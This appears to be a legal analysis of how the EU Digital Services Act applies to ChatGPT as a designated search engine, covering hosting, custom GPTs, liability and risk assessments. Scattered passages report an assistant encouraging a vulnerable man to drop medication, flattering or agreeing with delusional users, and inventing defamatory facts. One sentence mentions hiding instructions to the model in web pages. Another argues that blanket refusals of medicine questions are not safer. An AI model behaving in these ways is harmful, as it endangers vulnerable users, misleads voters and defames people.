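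Some scholars see the difficulty in the broader category to which intermediary services belong, "information society services". This is the EU term for commercial services that people request individually and receive online. Ershad Tavanadoost examined whether that concept still suits generative AI in *Reconceptualizing Information Society Services (ISS) in the Era of Generative AI* (August 2026). ChatGPT fits at least the ordinary meaning of the term, because OpenAI runs it as a business and delivers answers over the internet to people who ask for them.

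The three-category objection therefore leaves a gap in the law and gives no reason to treat ChatGPT search differently from Google Search. A critic who wants the search engine rules to cover Google Search but not ChatGPT search needs a relevant difference between them, and the obvious candidate is that ChatGPT writes its own text.

### Who writes the answer

Bassini and Palumbo explain that EU law gave intermediaries special treatment because, unlike content providers such as publishers, they do not exercise editorial control over what passes through them. A conventional search engine finds content that website owners have written, whereas an assistant generates content in response to a user's prompt. In his September article, Bassini places the difficulty at the boundary between compiling other people's content and "a more purely editorial activity". João Pedro Quintais, a law professor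 at the University of Amsterdam, similarly describes ChatGPT as part search engine, part platform and part something close to a publisher of its own content in The Next Web's *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (2026).

Hacker and colleagues supported the argument with a 2011 judgment about the marketplace eBay, in which the Court of Justice held that an operator can lose its neutral position by, for instance, promoting its sellers' offers. They reasoned that if promoting offers is too active to be neutral, writing the text must be even more so.

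That judgment concerned whether eBay could rely on the exemption from liability, and under the DSA a company can lose the exemption and still have an intermediary's other duties. The neutrality argument therefore matters much more for who is liable for an unlawful statement, which the next section discusses, than for whether ChatGPT search belongs in the category.

The General Court's 2025 ruling on the fashion retailer Zalando gives a better test, because the court had to decide whose information a mixed service was showing. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025), Zalando is not hosting when it sells its own stock, because that information comes from Zalando itself. It is hosting when it shows other sellers' goods, even though it checks the sellers' pictures and descriptions and changes or supplements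 them, because the information still originates "at least in part" from the sellers.

The ruling helps the Commission on the train question. If ChatGPT reads a railway company's notice about a strike and restates it, the information comes at least partly from the railway company, and rewording alone does not make it OpenAI's. But the parallel is incomplete. Zalando's sellers signed up to have their goods displayed, whereas most website owners never signed up with OpenAI. Publishers that supply content to OpenAI under partnership agreements are closer to Zalando's sellers. A model can also add material that no page contains. If ChatGPT invents a departure time, that time originates from OpenAI's service alone, just as Zalando's own product pages originate from Zalando. The ruling may not be final, since Zalando intended to appeal, according to heise online's *Classification as VLOP*.

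The authorship objection is therefore not a reason to deny the search engine label to answers built on web pages. It still applies to text with no outside source, and one sentence of a reply can contain both kinds of text. Bassini himself thinks that the definition, by leaving the format of results open, seems to prepare the way for treating web-based answers as search engine results.

### The functional reading in the X decision

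Schaal and colleagues find further support in the Commission's decision of 5 December 2025 to fine X. They note that the Commission took a "functional approach" to the word "provider" and suggest that it could interpret "search engine" the same way.

The text of the decision, which a committee of the US House of Representatives released in January 2026, offers them less than that. The dispute was about who had to answer for X's breaches. X argued that the European Commission could hold only its Irish subsidiary responsible. The Commission replied that companies under common control can form one economic unit, and it held that the Irish company, two parent companies and Elon Musk were together the provider. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) likewise describes the functional approach as a way to identify the provider.

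Nobody in that case doubted that X was an intermediary; X itself called its platform a hosting service. The European Commission wrote that the DSA's duties apply whatever a company's legal structure, "provided that an activity consists of the provision of an intermediary service", as Article 3(g) defines it. Whether ChatGPT meets this condition is disputed. The Commission also had more freedom to interpret "provider", which the DSA does not define, than it has with "online search engine", which the DSA defines at some length.

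Even the narrower reading is being challenged in court. X.AI Holdings, one of the parent companies, has asked the General Court to annul the decision, arguing among other things that the Commission's reading of "provider" conflicts with the DSA's text, context, history and purpose (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 16 February 2026*, 2026). If the court agrees, the analogy with search engines loses its basis. A ruling for the Commission would still be about corporate groups.

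The decision's method is more useful than its conclusion. The Commission interpreted "provider" by looking at the word's everyday meaning, its context, the law's objectives and the drafting history. A court would consider much the same things in reading Article 3(j). The objectives and drafting history favour including ChatGPT search. The context is less favourable, because it includes Article 3(g) and the rule for counting a search engine's users.

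### Answers without a search, and the word "indexed"

Under Article 3(q), only people who have seen information "indexed and presented" on a search engine's interface count as its users. Indexing web pages means collecting and organising them in advance so that software can find the relevant ones quickly. Article 3(j) does not mention indexing, and Lorente and Gardhouse warn against making too much of the word. Still, its use in Article 3(q) suggests that legislators thought of search engines as showing people indexed information.

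The wording of the legal definition is fairly easy to apply to answers that use search. OpenAI's search suppliers index the web and ChatGPT presents what they find, but the definition does not require the same company to do both.

The legal definition of a search engine is harder to apply when an assistant answers without searching the web. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT still works as a search engine in these cases, because training compresses much of the internet into the model's parameters, which it then uses to answer open questions. They cite Hernandez and colleagues (2024), who found that for many factual relations, a simple mathematical operation on a model's internal state approximates how the model recalls the fact. On this view, the parameters are a kind of index, and leaving out people who use ChatGPT without web search would put form above substance.

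An index connects terms to documents, so a search engine can return the document, show where a statement came from and drop a page whose owner objects. A model's parameters do none of this reliably, so the comparison with an index fails. Lorente and Gardhouse themselves concede that parameters do not reliably identify sources. Recital 119, on which they also rely, describes a chatbot that performs searches. They argue that answers produced with and without a search serve the same need for information. That may be a good reason for legislators to treat both alike, but it does not bring answers produced without a search within the present wording.

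The provision requires information to be both "indexed and presented". Lorente and Gardhouse at one point misquote this as "indexed or presented", though they quote it correctly elsewhere in the paper. With "or", anyone who read anything on ChatGPT's screen would count.

They also argue that OpenAI should count everyone who uses ChatGPT, because the software decides when to search. The Zalando ruling supports the opposite conclusion. The court accepted a count of all Zalando's users because the company could not say who had seen other sellers' offers. When Zalando and another seller offered the same item, both offers shared one page with identical pictures, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing, for example, a size. Zalando's own estimate of about 30 million users was based on the value of sales, which does not measure who saw which offers. OpenAI's software records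 each search, so the court's reason for counting everyone does not apply to ChatGPT.

The strongest objection is thus the second half of Barata's. He told Jahangir that only some of ChatGPT's features are search, "unless we completely denaturalize the notion of this kind of service". The wording of Article 3(j), the limiting phrase in Recital 119 and the counting rule in Article 3(q) all support calling ChatGPT search a search engine, but they give little support for calling all of ChatGPT one.

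### What a court would have to decide

An OpenAI spokesperson told PYMNTS for *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU* that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA". The Commission designated "ChatGPT", and Bassini notes that it remains open whether the Commission will apply the rules to the search features or to the whole service. Neither OpenAI's wording nor the Commission's would bind the EU courts, which decide for themselves what a law means.

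A court would first have to decide what makes any search engine an intermediary service. It could classify search engines as hosting services, or hold that Article 3(j) is enough by itself because legislators plainly meant to include them. The second answer is simpler and would avoid the strained arguments about storing queries. But it would mean that Article 3(g), which is worded as a complete list of the kinds of intermediary service, leaves one out.

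The court would then have to decide whether text that a model writes from web pages counts as a search "result", and the Commission has the stronger argument on this point. Finally, the court would have to decide how far the service extends. It could treat ChatGPT as one product that qualifies because it includes a search engine, or as two services that share an interface. If it chose the second, it would also have to decide how to treat replies that draw on both the web and the model's parameters, as most replies that use search probably do.

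Schaal and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that no court had yet interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI, and the press had reported no such ruling by early December. The General Court's Zalando judgment depended on the definition of a platform, and Amazon challenged the top tier's rules themselves on grounds of fundamental rights. If OpenAI let the deadline to challenge its designation pass, it probably cannot do so later by appealing against a fine, since EU courts do not normally let a company contest indirectly a decision it could have contested directly. It could still argue that a particular duty does not extend beyond search.

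The question could also arise if the maker of a different assistant disputed its own designation, or denied a national regulator's claim that it owes a search engine's general duties. A national court hearing such a dispute could ask the Court of Justice what Article 3(j) means, and the answer would apply to every assistant that searches the web.

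## The parts of ChatGPT that are not search

People often use ChatGPT for things other than searching the web, such as rewriting a letter, talking about a divorce, building customised versions of it for strangers to use, or sending a friend a link to a conversation. The definition of a search engine fits none of these activities well. The DSA could still apply to them, either because they are part of the service that the Commission designated or because they also make ChatGPT a host or an online platform.

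### Conversation without a search

Politico's reporters Eliza Gkritsi and Pieter Haeck concluded that the designation leaves most ChatGPT conversations outside the heavier rules. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* gives the example of a local election. The DSA should now apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates. It may not apply when the user discusses with ChatGPT whom to vote for, although that conversation could well include misinformation.

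The example sorts conversations by subject, but Article 3(j) depends on whether the service searches the web. ChatGPT might look up party manifestos before discussing a voter's choice, yet list the candidates in a past election from its parameters alone. Article 3(j) would then cover the first conversation but not the second, the reverse of the example. A conversation can also move in and out of search several times without the user noticing.

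Christel Schaldemose, a Danish socialist member of the European Parliament and one of the DSA's main negotiators, objects that ChatGPT is "much more than a search engine". She argues that the DSA's strongest duties don't cover risks from the chatbot itself, such as emotional dependency and manipulative or addictive design, and she has asked the Commission to explain how existing rules deal with them. These risks can arise without a web search. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a New York Times investigation of a vulnerable man whom ChatGPT encouraged to stop taking prescribed medication and to use more ketamine. In California, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine are suing OpenAI over his death.

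In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI then had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% meant roughly 1.2 million people worldwide. If 100 million people in the EU used ChatGPT in a week, the same rate would mean 150,000 people.

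OpenAI produced these estimates by analysing real conversations, using definitions it had reviewed with outside mental health experts. It warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably. The estimates are based on what people type, so they cannot show whether ChatGPT caused their distress, made it worse or helped. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because only OpenAI has the conversations.

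The Next Web, citing the insurer AXA's 2026 report on mental health, says that as many as 60% of adults worldwide use chatbots for therapy, a much larger number than OpenAI's. That figure probably includes anyone who has asked a chatbot about stress or mood. AXA's number measures how many people look for support, while OpenAI's measures how many appear to be in serious difficulty.

### Conversation as a "related system"

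Under Article 34(1), a designated company must assess risks from its service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating ChatGPT's chat function as such a related system. If they are right, OpenAI must assess the risk of emotional dependency even when no search takes place.

The argument depends on whether search and conversation are one service or two, a question that members of the European Parliament put to the Commission in 2025. If ChatGPT is one service, it already includes conversation, and the phrase "related system" is not needed to cover it. The web strategist Rob Hoeijmakers favours something close to this reading. In *Europe Has Decided ChatGPT Is a Search Engine* (2026), he points out that the Commission designated ChatGPT, not a product called ChatGPT Search, but adds that this does not make every answer a search result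 in law. He sees two products under one name, a public information service and a paid working environment, and expects that OpenAI may have to define and defend a boundary between them.

If conversation is a separate service, the "related system" argument faces an obstacle in Article 2(2), which excludes from the DSA "any service that is not an intermediary service" and any requirements imposed on such a service. OpenAI could argue that the Commission was using a duty that applies to search to regulate a service the DSA excludes. The factors listed in Article 34(2), such as recommender systems and content moderation, also support OpenAI's position, because they work in the background of a service, whereas conversation is a main reason people use ChatGPT.

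The model fits the phrase "related system" better than the chat function does. The same model writes answers with and without search, so if it tends to flatter users or agree with them too readily, it will do so in both. OpenAI can hardly assess how its search answers affect people's mental well-being without examining that tendency. Vermeulen and Lemoine similarly argue that, even if chat is not a related system, Article 34 allows scrutiny of how the model's training and design affect the information people receive. This would cover a good deal of ChatGPT's behaviour, but OpenAI could limit its tests to replies that use search. It might then never examine the effects of many months of companionship in which ChatGPT did not search.

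Article 34(1) also covers risks from "the use made of" a service. Someone who looks up a symptom and then spends an hour asking ChatGPT for reassurance has used the search engine at the start, and the rest of the conversation follows from that use. This is a reasonable basis for including conversations that mix search with other uses in a risk assessment, but it doesn't cover conversations that never involve a search.

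The Commission has not publicly settled the matter. In its designation notice, it lists negative effects on minors and on users' mental well-being among the risks to assess, but it gives the same list for Reddit and Roblox, and the list follows Article 34. The Commission's power to investigate any related system would help officials find out how the chat function works, but it does not by itself oblige OpenAI to change that function. In Il Sole 24 Ore, Bassini expects the Commission to be able to require protections for users' well-being inside the app, possibly including emergency mechanisms for people at immediate risk.

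Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, whose designation did not cover its messaging. Their comparison suggests that conversation could stay outside the heavier rules even though the Commission named the whole product. But the DSA keeps private messaging out of the platform category because the sender chooses who reads the message. That reason does not apply to ChatGPT, where only one person takes part in the conversation.

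The DSA covers Snapchat's private messages, because Recital 29 lists interpersonal communication services as mere conduits, whose operators owe the basic duties. If ChatGPT's conversations are neither search nor hosting, OpenAI owes no DSA duties for them. This difference is hard to defend as policy, because OpenAI's model writes one side of every conversation, while Snapchat's users write their own messages.

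### Chat histories as hosting

Hacker and colleagues object to treating generative models as hosts because the model produces the text. This objection applies to the replies but not to the prompts. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that anyone who types a prompt implicitly asks OpenAI to store it, because the conversation could not continue otherwise. They point out that Recital 14 requires a "direct request" before information counts as published, while the definition of hosting requires only a request.

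The argument that users request the storage of their data is more convincing for saved ChatGPT conversations than for a search engine's query logs. ChatGPT users know their conversations are stored, and they benefit because they can go back to them, continue them and upload documents to them. The argument is less convincing for temporary chats, which OpenAI keeps for 30 days even though the user has asked it not to keep them. Storage for training future models is also hard to describe as something users request, since OpenAI does it unless they opt out.

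If saving conversations counts as hosting, Articles 16 to 18 apply to it. Article 16 lets people report illegal material, but hardly anyone except the user can see a private conversation, so there would be few reports. Article 17 would require OpenAI to give reasons when it removes a user's conversations or suspends an account for breaking the law or its terms, so a user who lost years of saved conversations this way would learn why.

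Article 18 would matter more. It requires a host that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities. A plan to kill a neighbour, typed into ChatGPT, would qualify once OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI would not have to look for such plans, because Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor what users store. A suicide plan would generally not qualify, since it is not a crime. Hosting status would therefore do little for the people in distress whom OpenAI's figures describe.

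### Custom GPTs

In November 2023, OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users customize with instructions and, optionally, files. A teacher could write instructions for a Latin tutor, upload a grammar book and publish the result for anyone to use. According to Lorente and Gardhouse, only paying users can create custom GPTs, but any registered user can open the public ones, and people can search for them inside ChatGPT.

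A hosting service becomes an online platform if, at a user's request, it "stores and disseminates information to the public". Custom GPTs involve storage at a user's request, since creators upload material and expect it to stay until they delete it. Under Recital 14, information reaches the public when users of the service in general can easily get to it without further action by the person who provided it, whether or not anyone opens it. Information that requires registration can still be public if the service admits people automatically and nobody decides who gets in.

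A public custom GPT meets these conditions, as Lorente and Gardhouse conclude. A custom GPT shared only with certain colleagues does not, because a person selects who may use it.

It is harder to determine which information the creator publishes. Visitors can see the custom GPT's name and description, but normally not its instructions or files. The model writes the replies they see under the influence of those instructions. OpenAI could argue that creators publish only the name and description, and that the replies come from OpenAI.

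The designation of Roblox weakens that argument. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the Commission called Roblox a platform because its users spread third-party content to the public by creating and publishing games for others to play. Players experience what a game's code does without reading it. The Latin tutor resembles a Roblox game in this respect, though a game's creator controls what happens in it far more closely than the teacher controls the tutor's replies.

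OpenAI's better argument would be the exception for minor features that cannot work without the main service. Custom GPTs cannot run without ChatGPT, so whether the exception applies depends mainly on whether they are minor. Under Recital 13, the comments section of an online newspaper could be minor because the newspaper's main service is its own journalism, while comments on a social network are not. Custom GPTs could be a small extra to ChatGPT or a large library of user-made products. A regulator would need to know how many people use them, how prominently ChatGPT displays them and how much of ChatGPT's activity involves them.

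### Shared conversations and public feeds

ChatGPT users can create a link to a conversation, and anyone with the link can open it. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that this is not publication, because the conversations do not appear in a public directory or feed inside ChatGPT. Recital 14 supports their conclusion, because other users cannot easily find a shared conversation until the person who provided the information takes the further action of sending them the link or posting it somewhere.

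OpenAI does not check who opens a shared link, so the link can reach an unlimited number of people. That alone does not seem to make ChatGPT a platform, because the same is true of a link to a file in cloud storage, and Recital 13 keeps cloud services out of the platform category where publishing is only a minor feature. If a user posts the link on Reddit, the post is public and Reddit has a platform's duties for it.

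Lorente and Gardhouse think adding a public gallery or a search function for shared conversations would be enough to change whether ChatGPT counts as a platform. Meta has already done something similar with its assistant, Meta AI, by showing users' conversations in a public feed. Such a feed fits the definition of a platform much better than a link to a shared conversation does, because strangers can browse it without any contact with the people who wrote the prompts.

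Recital 14 could cause trouble for such feeds. Under it, information counts as published only if the user who provided it directly requested publication. Suppose an assistant's share button is so confusing that people post conversations about their health while believing that only friends will see them. They have pressed the button but have not knowingly asked for publication. A court would probably still treat the feed as a platform, since otherwise a company could escape the rules by designing a misleading button. Article 25, which bans deceptive interfaces on platforms, exists partly to prevent such designs.

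In a shared conversation, the user wrote the prompts and the model wrote the replies, but the user asked for both to be published. The prompts are enough for the platform definition because they are information that a user provided, though the replies matter for liability.

### Why no one knows how many people use them

OpenAI publishes a user count for ChatGPT search but not for custom GPTs or shared links. It has to count users of those features only if they are a platform. National regulators and the Commission can ask for updated figures under Article 24(3), but that power also covers only platforms and search engines, so they would first have to take the view that custom GPTs are a platform.

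It is also uncertain how to count users. Under Article 3(p), a platform's active users are people who have asked it to host information or who have seen information that it hosts and spreads. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that if ChatGPT's handling of prompts ever met the platform definition, everyone who submits a prompt would count, including someone who does so once and in private. Today the figure would be much smaller, because only the custom GPT feature has a good claim to be a platform, so the count should cover people who publish or open custom GPTs. It is unclear how much use is enough, because Recital 77 requires users to engage with the specific service but sets no minimum.

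Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether custom GPTs are near the threshold of 45 million users. Public feeds such as Meta AI's pose the same problem.

### What the platform label would add

The threshold matters only for the heaviest duties. Articles 16 to 18 apply to hosts of any size, and Articles 20 to 28 apply to every online platform except those run by small companies. If custom GPTs are a platform, OpenAI already has these duties for them, whether or not the Commission designates ChatGPT as a very large online platform.

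The adopted text (Council of the European Union, 2022) groups duties by the kind of provider they apply to. In the section for online platforms, only the rules on user numbers in Article 24 mention search engines.

| Article | What the provider must do | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Let anyone report illegal material, and decide on each report | Hosts, including platforms |
| 17 | Give users reasons for removals and suspensions | Hosts, including platforms |
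| 18 | Inform authorities of suspected crimes that threaten life or safety | Hosts, including platforms |
| 20 and 21 | Handle complaints free of charge and take part in out-of-court settlement | Platforms |
| 22 and 23 | Give priority to reports from approved expert bodies, and suspend users who often post clearly illegal material | Platforms |
| 24(2) | Publish EU user numbers at least every six months | Platforms and search engines |
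| 25 | Avoid deceptive or manipulative interfaces | Platforms |
| 26 | Identify each advertisement, who paid for it and why the user sees it | Platforms |
| 27 | Explain how recommendations work | Platforms |
| 28 | Protect minors' privacy, safety and security, and show them no advertisements based on profiling | Platforms |

Of Articles 26, 28 and 39, only Article 39, which requires a public archive of advertisements, applies to ChatGPT as a search engine. Articles 16 to 18 bind a search engine only if it is also a host, which remains disputed. Some reports assume that the search engine label brings all of these duties. PPC Land, for example, tells advertisers that Articles 26, 28 and 39 apply to all three services designated in August, which is right only for Reddit and Roblox.

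The difference matters in practice because OpenAI began showing advertisements to users of its free and cheapest plans in Europe in August 2026. According to PPC Land, OpenAI initially selects them by the topic of the conversation, the user's general location and the type of device. Article 26(3) bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as information about a person's health. That ban would be an obvious safeguard for people who tell ChatGPT about their depression, but it does not apply to search engines. EU data protection law still restricts the use of such data.

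Articles 25 and 28 come closest to addressing Schaldemose's concerns. Article 25 forbids platforms to design or operate their interfaces in ways that manipulate users or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. An assistant that pleads with a lonely user not to end a conversation might well break that rule. But the article excludes practices already covered by the EU's unfair commercial practices directive or data protection law, so it adds less than it appears to. Article 28 requires a high level of safety for minors, even without proof that a particular practice was deceptive.

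Calling custom GPTs a platform would not extend these articles to ordinary conversations, because each category's rules cover only the services within it. The library of user-made GPTs is the part of ChatGPT that best fits the platform definition, but Schaldemose's worries mainly concern the private chat. They apply to the library only where a custom GPT is itself a companion, such as a fictional boyfriend that one user has written and others talk to.

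Designating ChatGPT as a very large search engine would bring its duties closer to those of a platform. Article 35 lists measures that a very large search engine may have to take, including changes to its interface, age checks and parental controls. Articles 25 and 28 cover similar subjects for platforms, but they set a fixed standard, whereas under Article 35 OpenAI would choose the measures after assessing its own risks. The Commission could also apply more than one label. Under Recital 41, a provider whose services fall into several categories must meet the duties of each, so OpenAI could be a search engine for web search, a platform for custom GPTs and a host for saved conversations.

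### Liability for what ChatGPT writes

The Next Web argues that the platform label would have given OpenAI protection from liability. Platforms are exempt from liability for much of what their users upload, so calling a chatbot a platform would imply that the model's output is somebody else's content. On this view, the search engine label had the advantage of avoiding that implication. The Commission has not given this as a reason.

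The liability exemption in Article 6 does not depend on whether a service is labelled an online platform. It covers any service that stores information "provided by a recipient of the service", but only for that information. Facebook is a designated platform, but it cannot claim the exemption for posts that its own staff write. The only paragraph that mentions online platforms, Article 6(3), narrows the exemption. A marketplace loses its protection from consumer law claims if its presentation would lead an average consumer to believe that the marketplace itself is selling the goods.

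A search engine can also use the exemption if it counts as a host, but the exemption never covers information that comes from the provider itself. Under Recital 17, the exemptions establish only when a provider cannot be liable. Whether a provider they don't protect is liable depends on other law, such as a country's rules on defamation.

The worry is stronger if it concerns the Commission's reasoning. To call all of ChatGPT a platform, including private chats, the Commission would have had to explain which user-provided information the service spreads to the public. If it had pointed to the model's replies, OpenAI could have quoted that explanation in later lawsuits. A decision based only on custom GPTs would carry much less risk, because their creators do provide instructions and files.

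Suppose a user uploads an illegal image to a saved conversation. If OpenAI counts as a host, it is exempt from liability until it learns of the image, and then it must act quickly to remove it. Under Article 7, it does not lose the exemption just because it runs filters to detect such material. But if a user asks a harmless question about a local doctor and ChatGPT invents a criminal conviction, the exemption does not apply, because no user provided the false statement.

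Two German lower courts have placed responsibility for an AI assistant's output with the company that runs it, which gives little support to the argument OpenAI would probably make, that users cause the output by writing the prompts. In November 2025 the Munich I Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a copyright case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society, after ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its users were responsible, but the court held OpenAI responsible because its models determined what the output contained. In a reputation case two months earlier, the Hamburg Regional Court had issued an interim order against Elon Musk's company xAI over a false claim by its assistant, Grok, about the funding of the campaign group Campact.

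Cases that mix the user's content with the model's are less certain. If a user pastes in a defamatory article and asks ChatGPT to translate it, the accusation comes from the user but the model writes the wording. In the Zalando case, the General Court treated sellers' information as theirs even after Zalando had altered it, which helps OpenAI argue that it merely stores the user's material. But a provider that plays too active a role loses the exemption, and writing a translation is more active than correcting a product description.

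Custom GPTs raise the same difficulty. If a creator instructs one to tell visitors that a named doctor is a fraud, the accusation comes from the creator, and OpenAI can plausibly claim the exemption for storing the instruction. Its claim is weaker for what the model then writes to each visitor. In either case, OpenAI would have to act once it received a clear report, and a court could order it to stop the infringement under Article 6(4) even if the exemption protected it from damages.

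A shared conversation could contain the invented conviction from the earlier example. The user chose to publish it and may be liable for doing so, but OpenAI hosts the shared page and its model wrote the statement. If the user copied the same reply into a Reddit post, Reddit could claim the exemption, because one of its users provided the text.

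## What the search engine label requires of ChatGPT

The duties that OpenAI takes on in January 2027 concern ChatGPT's effects on people across the EU, whether or not any particular answer is unlawful. Liability rules, by contrast, deal with individual statements, such as an invented criminal conviction. OpenAI and the Commission have to work out what each duty means for a service that writes its own replies.

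### What OpenAI has to examine

Suppose a Lithuanian living in Spain asks ChatGPT how to register to vote in the next election at home. If ChatGPT doesn't search the web, it may give the deadline from an earlier election. If it does search, it may still rely on a party's website, leave out a condition, or link to a news story instead of the electoral authority's page. If thousands of voters receive the same wrong deadline, that is a foreseeable negative effect on an election, which Article 34(1)(c) requires OpenAI to look for.

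Article 34(2) of the European Union's law lists five features of a service that can influence the risks. In ChatGPT they would correspond roughly to these:

| Feature named in Article 34(2) | What it would include in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Recommender systems and other algorithms | The decision to search, the choice and order of sources, the links, the model's training |
| Content moderation | Filters on prompts and replies, and training that makes the model refuse |
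| Terms and conditions, and their enforcement | Usage policies and account suspensions |
| Advertising systems | The matching of advertisements to conversations, and the topics OpenAI excludes |
| Data practices | Memory, stored chats and the use of chats for training |

Because Article 34(1)(b) names media pluralism, Vermeulen and Lemoine also argue that OpenAI should assess how the way ChatGPT chooses and cites sources affects publishers' visibility.

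OpenAI must also consider deliberate manipulation. On a social network this usually means fake accounts, but with an assistant, someone might publish hundreds of web pages so that ChatGPT finds them and repeats a false claim, or hide instructions to the model in a page's text. The assessment must also account for regional and linguistic differences. OpenAI would learn little about the answer the Lithuanian voter receives by testing in English.

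AI companies already test their models, but Mathias Vermeulen told Jahangir that today's benchmarks cover narrow risks such as bias or deception, and that OpenAI could not simply reuse its existing work. A benchmark measures how often a model answers a fixed set of questions wrongly, whereas Article 34 requires an assessment of the severity and probability of harm among real users. In a hypothetical example, if two million people in the EU asked ChatGPT about voting procedures before an election, 3% received a wrong answer and a fifth of those did not check it, then 12,000 people would act on false information. A benchmark would supply only the 3%, so OpenAI would have to estimate the other numbers from its records and studies of its users.

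### When assessments are due and when the public sees them

OpenAI must finish its first yearly risk assessment by the day the duties begin. Before launch, it must also assess any new functionality that is "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks, but the DSA does not define which functionalities qualify. Google carried out such an assessment for AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, as Ferrari (2025) reported in *Google's AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU's DSA*.

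Personalised advertising in ChatGPT would be an obvious candidate for a prior risk assessment. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* (2026), OpenAI has told European users it will ask them to opt in before personalising advertisements. A new model is a harder case because it may change every answer while the screen looks the same. If "functionality" meant only visible features, OpenAI could make some of its most important changes without a prior assessment, but including every model update would require assessments several times a year. A sensible test would be to require an assessment when a new model behaves measurably differently on the listed risks.

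OpenAI began showing advertisements in Europe a week before the designation and four months before the duties apply, so it did not have to assess them before launch. Its first annual assessment should cover them.

The Commission and the Irish regulator will receive the results well before the public does. A company does not have to publish its risk assessment until three months after it receives the auditors' report, and OpenAI has about a year to complete its first audit. An assessment finished in January 2027 might therefore not be published until spring 2028. OpenAI may remove confidential information from the public version, but it must send regulators the complete text and explain the cuts.

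The first public document should be a transparency report on content moderation, due within two months of the start date and then every six months. It must include user numbers for each member state. Natali Helberger, professor of information law at the University of Amsterdam, told Jahangir that OpenAI might also have to disclose how it moderates the model's outputs. This is uncertain, because Article 3(t) of the DSA defines content moderation as action against material "provided by recipients of the service". A filter that blocks a user's prompt fits that definition better than a model that declines to answer. It is also harder for OpenAI to count the times that training has made the model vaguer about a subject than to count blocked prompts.

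### What OpenAI could change

OpenAI could mitigate risks in ChatGPT, as Article 35 requires, in many ways. For example, it could make ChatGPT search the web whenever a user asks about voting, prefer pages from electoral authorities and show the date of each source. If a user mentions suicide, ChatGPT could display a helpline for their country, end any role-play and encourage them to contact someone they trust.

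OpenAI could also change what ChatGPT refuses to do, although more refusals do not always make people safer. If ChatGPT declined every question about medicines, it would do well on a test for harmful advice, but some users would turn to worse sources. Article 35 requires companies to consider how their measures affect fundamental rights, including the freedom to receive information. OpenAI would also need evidence that a measure works. Counting the helpline messages ChatGPT displayed would show only that the feature was running. A better study would compare what people wrote after seeing the message with what similar users wrote without it.

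The company chooses its own measures. The Commission can publish guidelines for particular risks after a public consultation, but to force a change it would normally have to open proceedings and find that OpenAI's measures were inadequate. Article 36 gives it a quicker power when there is a serious threat to public health or security. If the European Board for Digital Services, where national regulators coordinate with the Commission, recommends it, the Commission can require a company to assess its contribution to the threat and take measures to address it for up to three months. The company would still choose the specific measures. In the first days of an epidemic, for example, OpenAI might make ChatGPT search the web for every question about the disease, because the model's parameters would contain nothing about it.

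### What published assessments contain

Google's reports give an idea of what to expect. Google (2025) assessed its risks in six steps: it classified risks, identified those relevant to each service, assessed the "inherent" risk, assessed its preparedness, identified mitigations and reported the results. The chapter on Search describes the service and its risk profile, then gives the results, with separate passages on AI Overviews and the removal of content. Much of the result depends on the preparedness step, in which Google judges its own safeguards.

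*From First to Second Iteration*, by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy, compared the first two rounds of companies' reports on elections and civic discourse. It found no substantive development in the second round, published in November 2025. Companies still described risks mainly as the work of "bad actors" who misuse a service, and paid less attention to the service's own design. That approach would suit an assistant especially badly, because ChatGPT can give a voter the wrong deadline, or agree for weeks with a user who is becoming delusional, without anyone misusing it.

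Companies are also difficult to compare. After the first round, civil society groups noted in feedback published by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, that companies had used different methods and formats. The European Board for Digital Services is supposed to bring the material together once a year, most recently in its *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). A critique of the Board's first report, *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), called it largely a descriptive compilation that did not deliver the risk-based approach the DSA promises.

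Because there is no common method, OpenAI will have unusual influence as the first company to interpret "systemic risk" for assistants. DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* points out that the term's meaning will depend largely on how companies first interpret it and how the Commission then enforces it.

### Recommendations without profiling

Article 38 requires recommender systems to offer an option without profiling, which on a video site can be a feed that ignores what the user has watched. It is less clear whether ChatGPT has a recommender system at all. Soon after the designation, Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), a policy adviser at the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, wrote in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that an algorithm chooses which sources ChatGPT fetches and cites, but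 the user sees one written answer and cannot easily tell what the system prioritised.

The definition of a recommender system in Article 3(s) seems broad enough to cover how ChatGPT chooses its sources. It includes systems that suggest specific information to users or prioritise it, "including as a result of a search". If ChatGPT reads twenty pages and links to three, it has suggested those three. The definition refers to online platforms, but this is hardly an obstacle, since a literal reading would leave Article 38 with no effect on any search engine.

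Article 38 uses the definition of profiling from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, interests or economic situation. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that ChatGPT's memory, which carries information from one conversation to the next, should count as profiling. If so, letting users switch memory off and open a temporary chat could satisfy Article 38. But she adds that a single conversation can reveal someone's occupation, illness, location and politics, and ChatGPT uses all of it for later answers in the same session.

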